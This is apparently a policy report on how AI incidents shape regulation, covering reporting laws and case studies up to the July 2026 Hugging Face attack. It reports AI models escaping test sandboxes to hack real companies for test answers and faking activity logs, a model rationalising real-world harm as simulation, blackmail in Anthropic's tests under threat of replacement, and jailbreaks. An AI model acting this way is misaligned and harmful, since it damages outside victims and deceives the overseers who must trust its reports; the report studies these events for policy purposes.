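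Schiff found 274 mentions of focusing events. Nearly 96% concerned developments such as technical advances, military rivalry, adoption of AI by industry and government, or AI's success at games. Of the 63 documents, 40 mentioned at least one event of this kind, while only 10 mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, hiring software that discriminated against women and crashes of self-driving cars had all been widely reported by then, but very few of these incidents appear in the documents.

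Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the documents, but they wrote about fairness and trust as general principles and seldom cited the cases that had made people worry. That fits Kingdon's idea that the policy and problem streams develop separately. It also shows a weakness in using incidents to change policy, since an official can agree that AI should be ethical without having to explain how a particular arrest went wrong.

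Schiff uses "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland, who would not count a computer's victory at a game, so the documents would contain even fewer focusing events by Birkland's definition. However, most of the documents are executive agency papers about research, skills and competition, which are unlikely to discuss incidents such as car crashes. Schiff allows that incidents may have influenced legislators without being mentioned in such papers. Birkland's method of counting testimony to Congress, where victims and their advocates can speak, might have found more events. One person did all the labelling, so nobody has checked how far another reader would agree.

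The other study, which Signé cites on social media and members' attention to AI, concerns Congress itself. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million tweets in which people used the AI hashtag, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to find which discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then tested whether a rise in one group's attention went with a rise in another's.

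In weeks when public tweeting about AI was unusually high (one standard deviation above normal), members of Congress tweeted about it 22% more than their average. The effect was 20% for tweets about innovation, under 4% for competition, and 13% for ethics, though the ethics estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Congressional tweeting had only a slight influence on public tweeting, at about 2%. A different statistical method, which tests whether attention in one week predicts attention in the following two, gave similar results.

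A 22% rise is only about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, and a tweet commits a politician to very little. People who use the AI hashtag are also more likely than the average voter to work in the industry, so Schiff's "public" may be mostly enthusiasts. The result for ethics does not rule out public influence, because the estimate was positive and based on little data.

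Schiff's model does not include focusing events. If a dramatic incident made both the public and Congress tweet in the same week, the comparison within weeks would show them moving together, and one would appear to be leading the other. His second method reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Over three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that dealt with ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share barely rose. Something other than public discussion on Twitter was bringing ethics to members' attention, but the study cannot show whether incidents were part of it.

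Both studies also predate the events of 2026 by years. They describe a time before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field knowingly used AI systems and no AI system had broken into a company.

### What companies have to report

Some governments now require companies to report certain incidents, so that officials don't have to wait for press coverage to learn about them. Mengesha and colleagues compared the main laws and found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had reporting rules specific to AI.

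| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they report | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | "Serious incidents", which involve actual harm |
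| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | The state | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Duty to tell the public | None | None | None |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports the 72-hour limit in *New York RAISE Act*. The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

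The laws differ most in breadth. The European law covers hospitals and employers that use AI as well as the firms that build it, but Mengesha and colleagues say it leaves out much that an ordinary person would call serious. The two American laws apply to a handful of companies. None of the three would produce anything like the aviation databases, in which investigators publish their findings. European reports go to different offices, and nobody is required to combine them.

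California keeps its AI incident reports confidential, and CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, and companies may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents it has received. The California Legislature's text also allows members of the public to report incidents, though it is not obvious how they would know about one unless a model had broken into their own computers.

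### Why the July attack fell below California's threshold

Of the two American laws, only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and it did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

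Two features of the law explain this. The first is the level of harm it requires. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, summarises the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that escapes its developer's control and steals data, but hurts nobody, does not reach that level. The second is the exemption for evaluations, which KQED gives as a reason because the models escaped during a test of their hacking ability.

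It is unclear whether the exemption applies, because it covers tests designed to draw out deception and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, the safety organisation METR later reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much closer to the deception the law describes, although a regulator would also have to find that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR published its report in late August, after Snow had given his view. Outsiders learned about the faked logs only because OpenAI had given METR access, so the state had little but the company's own account when judging whether it should have reported the incident.

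Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is running for Congress and has a political incentive to say so, but he is right that the vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. At the hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Because the reports are confidential, compliance is hard for anyone outside the government to check.

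Abraham and colleagues propose extending the European reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the least severe. They would also protect companies from liability when they report near misses, reasoning that firms hide events that might get them sued. This would probably produce more reports, but each would be somewhat weaker evidence that the event happened as described, because an admission that carries no legal risk is less convincing.

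### When the developer knows first

The company that built an AI system usually holds the best evidence of what the system did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases can hold only what somebody has published or volunteered, whereas developers can collect complete records of their own systems. But a developer may have records without reading them. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down on its own, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test only days later. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local.

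Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had led the company to review 141,000 of its own test logs, according to the transcript published by CalMatters (2026). The review found three occasions on which Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organisations after somebody mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic then notified the organisations. Had Hugging Face been less watchful, Anthropic might not have looked, and nobody would know about these incidents. KQED asks how many similar cases other developers have had and not mentioned. That number cannot be determined from any public record, or from the risk disclosures that listed companies make to investors, which *Whose Risks Count?* compared with the incident databases. When it was written, OpenAI did not file these disclosures, although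 it was linked to more incidents than any company that did except Alphabet, Google's parent.

The incident therefore lacks the simultaneous discovery in Birkland's definition. The public and most officials learned of OpenAI's part in the attack at the same time, on 21 July, but OpenAI already knew. A company that knows first can choose when to disclose an incident, finish its repairs beforehand and describe the remedy in the same announcement. Unlike an oil spill, an AI incident is often over before outsiders hear of it, and the first account comes from the company, which has the most to lose.

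Late discovery can also strengthen the effect. Anthropic's three cases had happened at different times, but they became news within ten days of OpenAI's statement, and Meta disclosed an incident in the same period. Kingdon thought a trend was harder to dismiss than a single disaster, and old incidents that companies find and publish all at once can look like a trend even if the rate of incidents has not changed.

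Stricter reporting laws would change who learns of an AI incident first, but officials and the public would still not learn of it at the same time. Under rules like California's, officials would hear of a reportable incident within days, and the public perhaps a year later, as a line in an annual summary. This would clearly improve supervision, but it may make incidents less likely to reach the policy agenda, because an incident reported to a few officials in confidence stays among specialists. In July, OpenAI made its public statement five days after Hugging Face's. A 15-day limit starting from Hugging Face's announcement would have given OpenAI ten more days to tell even the state.

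## Eight AI incidents and warnings before July 2026, and what followed them

Several AI incidents and alarms were already famous before the Hugging Face attack, and governments had had time to respond to most of them. This section compares eight of the best known, including two car accidents, the suicides of several teenagers, a scandal over faked images and an untrue story about a killer drone. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is a capability claim rather than an incident, and is included for contrast. For each case, the section covers what happened, who was harmed, who made it public, how people received it, and what policy followed within about a year. One year is a strict limit, since Birkland allowed disasters two years to show their effect, and the two cases from 2026 have not had even that long.

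### Two car accidents

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and publishes its findings, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". With each new label it dropped its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact,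 but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The human operator at the wheel, who was there to deal with this kind of failure, was looking at her phone.

Uber's management had made the accident more likely. The company disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and about five months before the crash it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could monitor its operators by video but rarely did.

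Brookings' *What Uber's autonomous vehicle fatality tells us about the future of place* describes heavy coverage of the crash in national newspapers, on specialist sites and on social media. Early accounts favoured the company. Government Technology's collection of that week's headlines included the Tempe police chief saying that Uber was likely not at fault and Bloomberg reporting that the victim had stepped out suddenly. The NTSB later concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It listed the operator's distraction first among the causes, followed by Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's weak oversight. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, Smart Cities Dive reported. The argument was therefore about blame, and nobody had a reason to dismiss the crash as hype.

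Uber stopped its tests on public roads the next day. A week later the governor of Arizona, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test there. Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, noted that this was unusual for a politician who had kept rules light to attract technology companies. But the suspension applied only to Uber. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that Arizona had not changed its requirements, so any other developer could still test its cars there as Uber had.

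Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, did more. Its transport department's task force on self-driving cars, set up in 2016, published testing guidance in July 2018. Task force members told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Under it, for example, companies testing above 25 miles an hour must put a second person in the car or give the single operator extra training. The guidance is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for a permit by the time of the NTSB's report, because they valued the state's approval.

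California's first rules for cars with nobody inside took effect on 2 April 2018, two weeks after the crash, but officials had finished writing them before it happened. Matching laws to events by date would therefore wrongly suggest that the crash prompted the rules.

The crash helped stop a bill in Congress called the AV START Act, which would have overridden state rules on vehicle design and let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 cars on the road that did not meet federal safety standards. The House of Representatives had passed a similar bill by voice vote in 2017. Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan* says the crash made already nervous senators more nervous, and a handful of them then kept the bill from a vote. Reason is a libertarian magazine that supported the bill, so it had no motive to invent an obstacle, though it may have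 preferred to blame panic over a single crash.

Opposition to the bill predated the crash. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California had come out strongly against it in December 2017. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) lists privacy and the loss of state powers among the objections, alongside safety. The bill's sponsor, John Thune, gave up in December 2018, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). Safety and consumer groups welcomed its failure in Consumer Reports' *Joint statement on failure of controversial driverless car bill* (2018). Like the earthquake engineers in Birkland's work, these groups were organised before the event and knew what they wanted. But they wanted to block a bill, which is much easier in the Senate than passing one. A count of laws passed would miss this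 effect.

More than three years after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within one day or face fines of up to $22,992 a day. Unlike California's later law on AI incidents, it also stated that most of what companies filed would become public. It came too late to count as a prompt response to the Uber crash, but it mattered a great deal in the next case.

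On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She survived with critical injuries. The collision made the news at once, but without the dragging, because Cruise left it out. On a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it failed to play. The written report that Cruise filed that afternoon also omitted it. The company gave NHTSA the full video that day but never corrected the report.

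California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED also reported that the failure to disclose was part of the reason. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, that the company laid off about a quarter of its staff, and that it offered $75,000 to settle a possible state fine of $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors could bring that charge because federal rules by then required a report, a requirement Uber had not faced five years earlier.

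San Francisco officials had been complaining about driverless cars for most of a year. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked the state to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand. In August 2023, days after the state allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV thought this too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

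Just under a year later, on 27 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed AB 1777. The law lets police issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and requires companies to provide a telephone line and a way for emergency crews to talk to the car. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office called it a direct response to incidents in San Francisco, including the dragging (*Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, 2024). But little in the law would have helped the woman who was dragged. It is much better suited to the problem of driverless cars blocking fire engines, and the fire department thanked the bill's author. The crash probably helped along a bill whose contents came from older grievances, the pattern that Birkland's oil spill and September 11 cases suggest.

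The change most clearly modelled on the Cruise case took two and a half years. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department could now limit a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation without taking away its permit. The Assembly's paper notes that these powers mirror the voluntary measures of August 2023. Officials had found taking away a permit too blunt and created narrower powers, a clear case of instrumental learning. The same regulations also allowed the industry to expand by opening the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks for the first time.

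### Three scares without a victim

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days the New York Times ran on its front page a conversation in which the chatbot told columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married, Fortune (2023) reported. Other users were posting their own odd conversations. In one respect Sydney was a better focusing event than any company test, because officials, reporters and the public saw the same transcripts at about the same time, and Microsoft had not planned any of it.

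Microsoft responded by limiting users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, explaining that long sessions tended to confuse the model, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Five days later it raised the limits to six and 60, with plans to allow 100 a day, as Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported. Gwern writes that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of the chatbot, treated the problem as an easily patched bug. That was reasonable given that users had mostly suffered unease, but it didn't explain why the model had behaved that way.

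No government is known to have taken formal action over Sydney. Six weeks later Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, but over the handling of personal data. The authority had a legal mandate to protect privacy, but none covering chatbot behaviour such as Sydney's declaration of love to a journalist.

The drone story was weaker still, since nothing had happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator kept it from earning points by refusing permission for a strike, the drone killed the operator. After trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders. News sites around the world ran the story in early June. The Air Force denied having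 run any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

This case fits the first of the four claims people make when they call an incident hype, that it was invented, although the mistake seems to have been innocent. Nobody investigated, promised anything or legislated. Even a true story might not have prompted much more action then, because the Pentagon had revised its policy on autonomous weapons only that January. The retraction also did some lasting damage, since anyone who wants to mock a later report of an AI system turning on its operators can point to the drone story.

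Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 lies between these two, because the model's behaviour was real but the situation was invented. The company published the result itself, the press covered it widely, and sceptics called it staged. In June Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers into similar scenarios. Most of them resorted to blackmail at least some of the time, so the fault was not peculiar to one model. The results also partly supported the sceptics, because the models hardly ever blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's.

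California's SB 53, which has an unusual clause on models that deceive their developers, became law four months after the blackmail test. At most, the test helped legislators imagine the problem, because Senator Scott Wiener had been working on the subject since the vetoed SB 1047, and the clause does not cover tests like this one.

### Teenagers who had used chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intimate conversations with one of the characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI and said that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Other families brought similar cases. OpenAI denied that its product had caused Adam's death.

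Each death was sudden for the family, but the public learned of it from a lawsuit months later. That makes each death a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. Unlike the victims of most incidents in the databases, the families could see what the system had done without relying on the company, because they found the conversations on their children's devices and accounts.

The dispute was over cause, because a company can argue that a teenager who killed himself may have been unhappy for many reasons. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a Dublin panel about which events might push governments to regulate AI. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said there that such causal links are hard to prove. In the case of social media, he said, campaigners needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before they had enough evidence,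 and conversations with a chatbot are more private than posts. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, thought more incidents would lead to more regulation anyway, because society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children".

The record so far supports Whitehead. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. The same month, bereaved parents, including Garcia, testified to a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots in California to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Companies must also remind known minors that they are talking to software, and people injured by a violation can sue. Newsom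 signed the law nine days less than a year after Garcia filed her lawsuit and about 20 months after her son's death.

This one set of cases led to attention, investigation, voluntary commitments and law, even though scientists had not settled how much chatbots contribute to suicide and no agency was responsible for supervising them. The law's remedies are modest and cheap, which may explain its success as much as sympathy does. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

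These deaths involved AI misbehaviour in the sense that the developers did not want their systems to encourage suicide. In the lawsuits, the plaintiffs instead accuse the companies of building products to keep lonely teenagers talking when they should have foreseen the result. Critics of AI hype often make a similar claim of negligence, and here it served as an argument for regulation.

### Grok and the European ban on "nudification"

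At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results as public replies, often under the victim's own post, so everyone could see what had happened. As with the oiled birds after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, people didn't need an expert to interpret the evidence.

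Musk's companies first restricted the image tool on X to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January 2026, said they would block edits that undressed real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Both acted under existing laws on online platforms. Britain had also passed a law in 2025 against creating such images, but it was not yet in force. Ministers brought it into force within weeks.

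Grok did what its users asked, so by this report's definition this was mainly misuse. The question of whether AI is dangerously powerful did not come up. Software that undresses people in photos had existed for years, and the scandal was that a large company offered it to anyone with an account.

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems for "nudification" since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The timing suggests that the Grok scandal contributed substantially. The ban came in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, six weeks before the scandal, without any such ban. Members of the European Parliament called for one in January, citing Grok, and the Parliament and the member states added it to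 the text in the spring.

But other factors also contributed to the ban. Campaigners had been asking governments to outlaw these tools long before the scandal, and in December 2025, before most people had heard of Grok's pictures, the British government announced that it would do so. The Omnibus was moving fast for a reason unrelated to the scandal. Governments wanted to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems before they took effect in August 2026. The Act had taken more than three years from proposal to law. Without a bill that had to pass by the summer, a ban would probably have come later and perhaps in a different law.

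The Grok scandal therefore seems to have determined when the ban came and which law included it, while the ban's content came from people who already wanted it. The same law also postponed the high-risk duties. As with California's driverless vehicle regulations, legislators combined a visible restriction with a loosening that the industry wanted, and the scandal may have made the loosening easier to defend.

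### Claude Mythos Preview and the June restriction

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find thousands of security holes in software the internet depends on. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix the holes first. Nothing had gone wrong and nobody had been harmed. Critics called the announcement marketing. The most prominent, Altman of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of using fear to sell the model.

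Later evidence weakens the charge of exaggeration. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small test network, although the network was weakly defended. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which the model had found while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers, who had no incentive to support Anthropic's claims, withdrew their proposal the next day. Critics have a better case when they question the benefits. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a review by the security firm VulnCheck that counted 217 of the flaws in Anthropic's public list as fixed and 4,866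 more as reported to the people responsible for the software. These figures are better evidence of how slowly people repair software than of whether the model can find flaws.

The announcement alarmed officials in several countries. Bracy wrote in June that governments that had spent 2025 relaxing AI rules were turning back to concrete risks, especially in cybersecurity, and dated the change partly to Mythos. President Trump signed an executive order that month asking for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most powerful models before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

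On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American firms may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) gives both dates. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the department acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of access to its models, had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

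Researchers had already found jailbreaks in practically every chatbot. Axios reports that the government and the industry had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak was severe enough to warrant alarm. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. President Biden had ordered companies to share the results of their safety tests, including tests for jailbreaks, but Trump had scrapped that requirement. Officials in June were therefore in much the same position as the California DMV in 2023. They were worried about a company, and their main formal power was to shut its product down.

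The Mythos announcement did not lead directly to the restriction. It probably made officials readier to treat a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards as urgent, since they had just learned what the company's models could do to other people's computers. The immediate cause was a jailbreak that Amazon and the government knew about first, and most of the public learned that there had been a problem only when the models disappeared. That is nearly the reverse of the simultaneous discovery in Birkland's definition, yet the government acted more forcefully than it had after any of the American cases above.

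The government acted through an order to one company, and Congress passed nothing. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely after negotiations, although the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" over the vetting, according to Axios. An analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

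The episode also bears on whether frightening announcements are good marketing. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, partly because it had convinced officials that its models were dangerous. A critic can answer that the company did not foresee this, and that the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. After June, though, an AI company that advertises how dangerous its product is has to consider that the government may believe its claims and act on them.

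### How the cases compare

The table scores each case on Birkland's features and records what followed within about a year. "Order" in the last column means a binding decision against one company that left the general rules unchanged. "Suggested" harm means that nobody was hurt but people feared worse.

| Case | Sudden | Rare | Harm | Identifiable victims | Public and officials learned together | Attention | Official investigation | Voluntary commitment | Binding rule |
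|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Actual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Order |
| Sydney, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Suggested | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Air Force drone, 2023 | No | Yes | None | No | Yes | Brief | No | No | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Actual | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | No | Yes | Suggested | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
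| Teenagers' deaths, from 2024 | No | Partly | Actual | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Actual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Yes | Suggested | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Order |

Every case attracted attention, so attention cannot explain why only three led to a general rule. All three had victims whom the public could identify. Suddenness mattered less than Birkland's definition suggests, because the public learned of the teenagers' deaths slowly and the deaths still led to a law.

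An existing regulator made the response faster. Arizona's governor, Ducey, acted against Uber in eight days, the California DMV acted against Cruise in 22 days, and Ofcom acted against X in about two weeks. But a regulator was not necessary for a law, since nobody supervised companion chatbots when California legislated on them. In Arizona, a regulator and a pedestrian's death were not enough to produce a law, because Ducey could stop Uber with a letter and did not want to write rules for the rest of the industry. The places that did make rules already had a bill or regulation under discussion, or had legislators who quickly wrote a modest one.

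A regulator can also act with hardly any public pressure. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the DMV promptly took away the company's permit for driverless testing. Few people outside the industry remember the crash. Agencies that license a product can respond to a small failure because they do not have to persuade a legislature first, but most AI models in 2023 and 2025 did not need a licence.

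The rules also came from cases that were alarming without any theory about what a stronger system might do: a car that dragged a pedestrian, a chatbot that talked to a suicidal boy and a tool that undressed women. Sydney, the drone and the blackmail test are the cases that most interest people who fear a loss of control over AI, but they led to some limits on chat length and no rules. The Hugging Face attack had both an identifiable victim and a frightening implication, but the victim was a company, and companies arouse less sympathy than children.

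Eight cases cannot prove any of this. They are all famous, and an explanation of political attention has to account for why some incidents become famous. Little-remembered incidents, such as Pony.ai's, might show rules made without victims, or victims whom legislators ignored. Other cases would also give a different picture. Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that high-profile incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance have driven AI policy. Their examples, none of which followed a single dramatic event, are the resistance to an algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications, an Illinois law on the use of AI in job interviews and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves.

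Chance is a possible explanation too. If three of the eight cases led to a general rule and luck decided which three, all three would fall among the four cases with identifiable victims about 7% of the time. The result also depends on individual judgements in the table. If AB 1777 was a response to blocked fire engines, Cruise loses its "yes" and only two cases led to rules. Luck would then put both in the group with identifiable victims 21% of the time.

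## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and how it was received

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an unidentified intruder had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system", meaning software that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It guessed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a downloadable model that had none.

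Neither guess was right. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had caused what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". During a difficult test of their hacking skills, the models had used previously unknown software flaws and stolen credentials to escape a sealed test environment and break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test answers.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and consisted of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that the agent ran every destructive command in a mode that only simulates the result. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to the timeline OpenAI published on 26 August, the alert that led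 to this discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review its own test logs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The review began on 23 July and had found the three break-ins by the next day. They came from six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

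All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, a start-up that runs security tests for AI companies. The instructions for Anthropic's model, Claude, stated that it had no internet access, but it did because the two companies had misunderstood each other. In one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web address, so Claude attacked the real company.

The three versions of Claude behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Another reasoned that planting malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Fifteen real systems downloaded the software. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

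By September Anthropic's count had risen to four incidents, as Paganini (2026) reported in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. In a simulated repeat of the planted-software case, Anthropic found that its later models took harmful actions much less often, but still "at concerning rates". These models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

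Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, again during a test by Irregular (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The fictional target in Irregular's test shared its name with a real company (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that the model stopped when it realised this, that it had done no damage and that the incident was not a case of misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

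Google had known since the end of July. It did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed the story only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

In the next case, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, early on 19 June, Australian time. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime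 minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to Altman about the delay and described the breach in a speech to the United Nations.

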